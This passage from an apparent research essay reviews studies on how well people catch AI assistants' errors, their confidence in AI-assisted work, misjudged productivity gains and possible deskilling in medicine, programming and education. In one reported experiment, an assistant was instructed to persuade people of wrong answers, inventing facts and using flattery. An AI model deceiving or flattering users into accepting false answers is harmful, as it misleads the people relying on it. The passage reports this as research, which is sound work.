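People who catch few errors at first might still learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. People answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the person's original answer.

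The table gives the share of people who adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Jones and colleagues had expected trust to grow as an assistant proved reliable, but they found that it mostly started high and fell only when people learned of errors.

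The 61% is less dramatic than it looks because these people had an average confidence of only about 20% in their original answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of people in the experiment would have switched by chance. The bottom half of the table is more worrying. There, the assistant argued against correct answers in which people had 95% confidence on average, and without feedback it persuaded more than four in ten of them to abandon those answers.

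People often recognised that the assistant was unreliable but still relied on it. Those who had feedback on the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 and found it less likeable than the good one, yet most still adopted its last answer, possibly because they had no better one. This counts somewhat against the idea that missing errors is a problem particular to satisfied users.

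Jones and colleagues also tested whether true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. Arguing for the true answer gave the assistant almost no advantage among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident. People could barely distinguish true answers from false ones on questions they knew little about, which are the ones they have most reason to ask. Those who called themselves experienced in the subject were no better at resisting persuasion, but those who liked effortful thinking were.

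The assistant had instructions to persuade people as effectively as possible, making things up if necessary, so it was probably more convincing than one making an honest mistake. When its first message included flattery, its odds of success were 2.5 times as high. That fits the worry about assistants that try to please users, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and the assistant may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

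### When half the answers are wrong

The main objection to all these experiments is that their assistants are wrong far more often than real ones. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and the one the doctors used was wrong on half the cases. It is sensible to accept nearly everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and people may bring that habit into the laboratory.

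Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, try to measure how often people catch an assistant's errors by using AI advice that is almost always wrong. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, where the researchers simply displayed the AI's answer and no money was at stake, the figures were 35% and 1%.

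The researchers argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool wasn't reliable. But the participants didn't know that. From their point of view, an assistant that usually knows things had offered an answer. The researchers also found that newer models were often right on most of the same questions. The experiment shows that having an answer available makes people much less willing to admit ignorance, but not that following the answer was unreasonable given what they knew.

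Financial stakes changed behaviour only a little. In another of the experiments, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they had a better than even chance of being right. With AI available, these stakes raised the share who declined from 2% to 8%. People also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27.

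Experiments probably understate the share of errors that people miss in daily life, because their error rates are high. When errors are common, people see more of them and become warier, at least if they get feedback. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people adopted a false answer 96% of the time after four right answers, but 71% after two right and two wrong. These figures are only a rough indication, since they come from just 45 people.

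Signal detection theory predicts the same thing even for a perfectly rational user. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and *a* is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, the best criterion is

ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) / sensitivity.

The best criterion for rejecting an answer is zero when half the answers are wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, a user with the sensitivity of Shaw and Nave's motivated group (1.22) should set a criterion of about 2.4, and would then reject only about 4% of the wrong answers. If accepting an error does five times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the best criterion falls to about 1.1, and the user should reject about 32% of the wrong answers. A low catch rate in daily use could therefore be sensible, unless the user could easily raise sensitivity by consulting a good source.

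People can miss a larger share of an assistant's errors and still accept fewer errors overall if the assistant is wrong less often. If an assistant is wrong half the time and a user accepts 80% of its wrong answers, the user accepts 40 errors per 100 answers. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, a user who accepts 96% of the wrong answers accepts fewer than five.

Other features of the experiments probably make people look worse at catching errors than they are. Researchers choose errors that are hard to spot, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids. Most participants also have little to lose from a wrong answer. In daily life, someone planning a trip can open the railway's website and will care whether the train exists. It isn't clear how much these features offset the effect of the experiments' high error rate, and the amount surely differs between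 a train time and a historical date that nobody will look up.

### When people reject right answers

Underreliance, or ignoring good advice, gets less attention, perhaps because it is less newsworthy. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected correct answers between 7% and 33% of the time after choosing to open the chat. In medicine, there is evidence that people fail to benefit from assistants that outperform them.

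Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some doctors could use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model would have done much better if they had copied its answers. Some may have rejected good suggestions, but others may have asked narrow questions and never received the diagnosis the model would have given if shown the whole case.

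In Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, members of the public using a model identified conditions less often than the model did on its own. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the gap can arise from how people and the model interact, as well as from the model's errors.

Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI systems of many kinds. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

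The break-even rule for checking shows how that can happen. Even if rejecting a wrong answer takes no time and always leads to the right one, overriding the assistant raises accuracy only if *a*, the share of its answers that are right, is below a limit:

*a* < *H* / (*H* + *F*).

If people reject answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would be more accurate accepting everything once the assistant is right more than 73% of the time. For the group with incentives and feedback, this limit is 84%. If accepting an error does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, the limits rise to 93% and 96%, close to how accurate assistants now are on many ordinary questions.

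These limits are rough, because people would presumably reject fewer right answers from a better assistant. Still, they imply that a contented user who accepts everything from a good assistant can end up with fewer mistakes than a wary user who judges answers by instinct. The wary user does better by looking up the few answers that matter most, because checking a reliable source raises *H* much more than *F*.

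## Confidence in work done with AI

Looking up the few answers that matter most works better if people can tell roughly where the assistant has gone wrong. The fourth premise of the concern about satisfied users is that they mostly can't, because an error they miss feels like a correct answer. If so, people should be about as confident when they accept an error as when they get something right.

Confidence can be about three things. Someone who translates a letter with ChatGPT may be confident in ChatGPT's French, in the finished letter, or in their own French. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the facts. A person who thinks 15 of their 20 answers are right is well calibrated if 15 are right and overconfident if only 10 are. Even a person who estimates the total correctly may not know which five answers are wrong, so researchers usually measure that knowledge separately.

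### Law-school questions with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, measured all three kinds of confidence. The 246 participants answered 20 logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools next to a chat window running GPT-4o, and had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had got right, how many they would have got right without AI, and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone.

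| | Participants' estimate (out of 20) | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participants without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The 9.5 figure comes from an earlier study in which 3,543 other people answered the same questions without AI. The 17.7 figure is rough, because the spread of the answers suggests that a few people typed in impossible numbers.

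People with ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points higher than the earlier group, but they overestimated their own scores by 3.5 points, which the researchers round to four. Much of this overestimate may come from misplaced confidence in ChatGPT, which participants expected to do far better than it did. Before answering the questions, they predicted a score of 16.0 with ChatGPT's help. Afterward, their estimate was slightly less accurate.

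*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, makes a causal claim in its title that the second experiment in the study does little to support. That experiment had 452 participants, included a group without AI, and offered everyone money for estimating their score accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score (out of 20) | 17.1 | 13.6 |
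| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they overestimated by 3.8 points with it and 3.9 without it. But people using ChatGPT recognised a smaller share of their mistakes. They thought they had made about three and had made nearly seven, while people without it thought they had made about six and had made ten.

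The confidence ratings are a more direct test of the premise, which nearly holds. People with ChatGPT were only 3.4 points less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from the same person at random, the right one has the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 61% without AI and 50% by chance. People are only slightly able to tell which of their answers are wrong, and ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made them worse at it.

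According to HIIT, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, which may have deprived them of cues about how well they were doing. Participants in the preprint's first experiment sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 questions, an average of 2.4, so some must have sent many more. About three-quarters of the prompts were largely copied from the questions. Asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, without assessing its answers critically. More conversation could plausibly have improved participants' estimates of their own performance, but the researchers did not test this.

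Participants who rated their own technical knowledge of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was about .2 in both experiments, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. The link could have come from people who generally think well of themselves and so overrated both their knowledge and their scores.

There is less evidence that AI inflates people's confidence in their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners underestimated their scores on a final test, with no detectable difference between those who had used AI and those who had not.

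### Confident answers about films

The assistant in the law-school experiments was right about two-thirds of the time, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues designed the one in their film-trivia experiments to be wrong almost every time. Three of their results stand out, though they come from different comparisons. In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. Across the conditions without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the only experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

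Some people in that experiment also had ten cents at stake on each answer.

| | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% |

If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, people without AI were quite well calibrated. With AI and no money at stake, confidence was about 66 points too high. Part of the rise could have come from people no longer answering "I don't know", which they would presumably have rated low. But only 17% of responses without AI were "I don't know". Even if people had rated all of these at zero, average confidence in the other responses would have been about 36.

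The prospect of losing money by trusting a bad answer made people consult the AI less and answer somewhat more accurately, but it hardly changed their confidence. Their average confidence fell from 75.9 to 73.5, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The size of the gap depends on the experiment's design, since the same level of confidence would be perfectly calibrated if the assistant were right 76% of the time. The experiment does show that having an answer available can greatly raise people's confidence, even when the answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who consulted the assistant in their study became more confident even when it misled them.

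### Whether students notice AI's influence

People may be more inclined to check an answer when they know it came from the assistant than when they think they worked it out themselves. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this awareness with 342 students at a Chinese university. For each of 24 tasks on logic, data or the credibility of a claim, students first gave their own answer. Two-thirds then consulted ChatGPT before giving a final answer, and half of those also answered three questions about their reasoning. After each task, all the students learned whether they had been right.

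Students who used ChatGPT without the extra questions accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations. They recognized that it influenced them, rating its influence at 5.2 out of 7, but their ratings were only weakly related to whether they had followed it on a given task (a correlation of .24, compared with .51 for students who answered the extra questions). Ren concludes that these students tended to underestimate their reliance.

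That conclusion goes beyond the data. Ren put the ratings and the behaviour on a common scale by measuring how far each student was from the average of all the ChatGPT users. Such scores can show that, relative to its behaviour, one group reported less influence than another, but not that either group underestimated the influence.

The published figures also conflict. Students in the first group reportedly gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 59% of tasks. If they also accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations, they could have got at most about 51% of the tasks right, yet Ren reports 72%. The study is therefore weak evidence about awareness until someone explains the discrepancy.

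### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge how much time an assistant saves as well as how accurate it is. The best-known example is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues collected 246 real tasks from 16 developers, all from software projects the developers knew well, and randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterward they believed AI had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed.

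The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with later tools (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new developers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the developers most enthusiastic about AI often refused to take part. METR also considered it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

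METR (2025) considered the developers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. It also affects how far we can trust newer reports of large gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

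A threefold gain may still be possible. METR (2026) used a language model to analyse transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated that they completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with an AI coding tool. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that ordinary users make a similar mistake on small tasks. Their experiments, with 2,691 people, used tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save an average of 56 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, AI added ten seconds. People predicted fairly well how long they would take alone, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected, largely because writing prompts took time. That time would matter much less in a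 task that takes hours.

Using AI made the misjudgement worse. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe it was faster.

### When an unseen error feels like success

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people examine their work. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, similarly attributes the Aalto results to smooth explanations, which make people think they have understood more than they have. This is plausible, but the Aalto researchers didn't vary how fluent the answers were,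 and people without AI overestimated their scores just as much.

Consequences may matter more, because the user remembers an error as a success if nothing bad follows from it. Suppose a user thinks an assistant's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and then receives 50 answers without noticing a mistake. If the user would notice every mistake, this record has a 36% chance of occurring at the lower rate and only a 0.5% chance at the higher one, so the user should be about 99% sure that the lower rate is correct.

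If the user notices only one mistake in ten, the same record has a 90% chance of occurring at the lower error rate and a 60% chance at the higher one. The user should then be only 60% sure that the lower rate is the true one. A user who assumes they would have noticed any mistakes will still be 99% sure, and will be satisfied for the same reason. More use won't correct this, because the user will count each hidden error as another success.

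On this account, confidence and reliance should fall when people learn about errors. They did in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where four wrong answers in a row made people warier only if someone told them the answers were wrong. When code fails to run, users learn of the error within seconds without anyone telling them.

Developers in METR's first trial had good feedback on mistakes in their code but not on how AI affected their time. They could run the code, and other developers typically reviewed it before it became part of the project. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

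Running code gives users quick feedback, but it reveals only some kinds of error. A payroll script that rounds every payment down will produce payslips without any error message, and the programmer may be more confident in the script after seeing it run.

Ren's students may be an exception to the account, since they accepted 62% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations despite learning the result of every task. But that figure is an average over all 24 tasks, so they might have become warier towards the end. Students also can't tell from an assistant's mistake about a graph whether it is wrong about the next logic puzzle.

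People who like an assistant may also avoid the comparison that would test their opinion. In METR's second trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that they estimated would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. That estimate may well be right, but developers can't check it if they never do such tasks by hand.

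## What happens to skills when the assistant does the work

A developer who never does a 20-hour task by hand gets no practice at it, and without practice may become worse at judging the assistant's work. The fifth premise of the concern about satisfied users is partly that the ability to check this work weakens over months of use.

"Deskilling" can mean losing a skill, never acquiring it, or no longer needing it, and each needs different evidence. An airline pilot who flew by hand for years and now mostly watches an autopilot may lose a skill, which researchers could detect by testing the same pilot before and after the switch. A pilot who trained with an autopilot always on may never acquire the skill, which researchers could test by comparing that pilot with pilots who trained without one. A navigator who learned to find a ship's position from the stars may no longer need to do so. To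 establish that, researchers would have to show that ships are just as safe with navigators who can't do it, including when the equipment fails.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Bainbridge's 1983 paper is the classic account of how automation takes away practice. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which are mostly routine. Operators kept up their skills by doing that routine work, so their skills fade without it. Meanwhile, their remaining work gets harder, because the faults that still reach them are the unusual ones. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than before.

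She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on that experience, which their successors would not have. A plant might therefore run well for years after automation and develop problems only when the older staff retired.

The argument applies imperfectly to AI assistants. A failing industrial plant usually sets off an alarm, but the user of an assistant has to notice wrong answers without one, so losing skill may do more harm. But the user can do the next task by hand at any time, so the loss is easier to prevent.

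### Colonoscopy without the AI

Sánchez looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI and found only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres began using a program that marks possible growths on colonoscopy video, on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

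The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

A change of habit seems a more likely explanation than lost practice. Lost practice is unlikely because the doctors did only 18% fewer unaided colonoscopies in the second period than in the first, and three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the program become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. This would be closer to complacency that continues when the program is off than to a lost skill.

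The results from the days with AI are also odd, because doctors using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly below the 28.4% they had found unaided before it arrived. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors had only become worse without it, their rate with it should have been at least as high as the old one. The gap could be chance, but something else may have changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

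The decline was also uneven. The adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If each group had kept its old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in roughly 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them seen by the five women. Rates fell most at centres that started with high rates, which is what happens after an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

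Three of the researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating in reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics. Longer studies have so far given little support to the hypothesis that doctors lose skill by using AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in the procedures they did without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the detection software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a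 loss.

### Programmers learning a new library

It is easier to test whether AI help keeps people from learning a new skill, because researchers can randomly choose which learners get help. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

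The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on debugging (finding and explaining faults in code), a skill programmers also need to catch an assistant's errors. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown by question type. They think the group without AI learned debugging by running into more errors and having to fix them.

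They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
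| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. So half of the AI users appear to have scored no worse for using it. But the groups are small, and people chose their own approach. Better programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts, and might have done well on the quiz anyway.

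Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which favours handing over the work, and gave the quiz straight afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a few weeks with Trio. It does show that enjoyment is a poor measure of learning, since both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks a good deal. But the AI group gave lower ratings when asked how much they had learned, so they seem to have had some idea of what they had missed.

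### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

High-school pupils in Turkey were less aware of it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand of them. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their usual books and notes. All then sat an exam without AI.

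During practice sessions, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the pupils without AI. Yet users of the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and users of the hint-giving version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A pupil whose practice marks rise by half has good reason to be pleased with the chatbot and sees no sign of a problem until the exam.

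Even brief use of an assistant can measurably affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some could use an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the solutions, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, these people solved 71% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. In the smaller experiment, the figures were 57% and 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, and the assistant probably helped some weak participants avoid exclusion.

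In the larger experiment, 61% of those offered the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as those who had worked alone. The answer and hint groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand, but they had again chosen how to use the assistant.

Adults can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Those who had typed "answer?" a dozen times probably hadn't warmed up, or saw no point in trying once the assistant was gone. Liu and colleagues had told everyone that pay didn't depend on right answers. In the smaller experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the larger one, the gap was 10% to 7%, which could be chance. The result is therefore better evidence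 of reduced effort than of lost ability, but reduced effort would harm users' checking just as much.

### A month of judging the news

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens with repeated use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

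Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of that drop came from mistaking fakes for real items.

The abstract describes this as a sign that AI may degrade people's long-term ability to detect misinformation, but another result counts against that. At the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that drop could be due to chance. If people had lost a skill, they should have lacked it then too. They did markedly worse only right after using the chatbot, perhaps because they were tired or had come to expect its help. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom could explain part of the decline.

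Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants (27%) as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and ended by crediting the chatbot with teaching them. One complained in the first session that the chatbot cited no sources, but said in the last that it had taught them to cross-reference credible ones. The researchers say these people felt more able while their performance declined, but report accuracy only for all 67 together, so these 18 may have improved. The grouping is also loose, since the paper uses the same participant as an example of two different types.

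### When AI explains instead of producing the work

Other experiments have found no harm, or clear gains. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with a code generator did as well without it as those who had never had it. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those given no help improved by 1.85%. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* describes a randomised trial in Ghana in which about 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot twice a week. The chatbot gave hints first, and a worked solution only if pupils were still stuck. They finished 0.36 standard deviations ahead of their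 classmates, a large gain for a school programme.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research on generative AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected met their standard for strong causal evidence. They concluded that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Students often reported a better experience with AI even when they learned no more than others, which is further evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to learning.

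One of the studies they describe, by Rismanchian and colleagues, is valuable because it looks at ordinary use on a large scale. On an online mathematics platform for American schools and colleges, some practice problems are plain text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so its role is an inference, but it is hard to think of another reason why results for the two types of problem diverged then.

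The advice to give hints instead of answers isn't always right. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, also in the review, 199 American college students practised with GPT-5. Those who got the right answer with an explanation straight away scored higher on a later test than those who got encouragement and hints first. The explanation may be what matters, because a pupil can learn from reading why an answer is right but not from just copying it down.

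Few of these studies measured long-term effects. The follow-up tests that found lasting gains took place between three days and a week later, and Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether gains persist for longer. The evidence also doesn't yet show whether the losses persist for longer.

### How fading skill and less checking feed each other

Checking takes skill, and doing it is a way to practise that skill. If people check less, they may get worse at it, which gives them less reason to check. This could happen to the office worker used earlier to illustrate the rule for when to check. A wrong figure loses the worker 500 minutes, a check takes 5 minutes and makes 1% of right figures wrong, and the assistant is now wrong 5% of the time.

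| Share of errors that a check corrects | Net time saved per check | Assistant's errors that get through, per 100 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.25 minutes | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.75 minutes | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.25 minutes | 3.0 |
| 30% | −2.25 minutes | 5.0, because the worker stops checking |

As the worker's skill fades, the number of missed errors rises slowly at first. Once checking is no longer worth the time, the worker stops doing it and misses every error. Stopping also ends the worker's remaining practice, so skill may keep falling. Each decision is sensible in itself. The worker may even become more satisfied with the assistant, since a less skilled checker notices fewer of its mistakes.

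The rule gives this result because it counts only the benefit of a check to the figure being checked. Checking also helps the worker stay able to check later figures. In the bottom row, checking would still be right if that practice were worth more than 2.25 minutes of the worker's time.

A better assistant can also start the process. If it is wrong on only 2% of routine figures, even a skilled worker should accept them unchecked. A year later, the worker might use it for a harder subject, where it is wrong 5% of the time. Checking would now be worthwhile if the worker still had their old skill, but not if their checks have come to correct only 30% of errors.

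Nobody has followed one group through this whole cycle, and the evidence for its parts comes from different groups. Shen and Tamkin's programmers became worse at debugging than if they had done the work themselves, and inexperienced radiologists were more easily misled by wrong suggestions about mammograms. The decline might also stop early, because people practise in other parts of their lives and some errors cause enough trouble to make them careful again.

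### Which skills people can afford to lose

Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in the colonoscopy study as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, much as they did with calculators and autopilots. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to maintain the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

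The comparison with calculators is a good one, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. Calculators made long multiplication unnecessary, but people still need a sense of how big an answer should be to catch mistakes. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so most wrong results come from the person pressing the keys. Someone who works out 48 × 52 and sees 24,960 can tell that a zero has slipped in if they know the answer should be near 2,500.

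People who use an assistant need to know enough to notice when its output is wrong, which is sometimes much less than they would need to know to produce it. A doctor can look at the spot that a program has marked on the screen, and anyone can see whether a suggested crossword answer fits the squares. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because people can easily fix mistakes in syntax (the grammar of a programming language) with an AI query or a web search. They tested whether people could read code, debug it and understand the ideas behind it, because people need those skills to supervise a machine that writes code.

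Supervising may also require new skills. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of developers who work with AI, reports that fluency with these tools was a separate skill that seniority didn't reliably predict. Some developers could understand code they hadn't written because it followed a shared convention. That works only if the code does follow the convention, so someone still has to be able to spot where it doesn't.

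In other kinds of work, judging the output takes nearly all the skills needed to produce it. Sánchez suggests that checking an open-ended diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as reaching one. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, worry about trainee surgeons who always get a diagnosis and a plan from AI before forming their own. They argue that an experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of cases, but a trainee may have only the recommendation to rely on, and could become very good at verifying answers without learning to generate them. If Sánchez is right, the trainee would not learn to verify well either, because they could confirm a correct diagnosis but would have little chance of noticing a wrong one.

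A lost skill is also easier to recover while someone else still has it. An experienced doctor who has stopped practising the skill can start again, and can teach a trainee who never learned it. A hospital that wrongly decides the skill is unnecessary will have much more trouble restoring it if everyone who learned the work by hand has retired, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants.

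## Critical reflection on beliefs, values and decisions

Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a job or forgive a friend can't count on later learning that the advice was wrong, as a trainee surgeon who accepts a wrong diagnosis might from a scan or a colleague. These questions have no established correct answer, so the main test of the advice is whether the person's own reasons support it. The second half of the fifth premise is that people who rely on assistants lose the habit of applying that test.

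### How reflection differs from checking a fact

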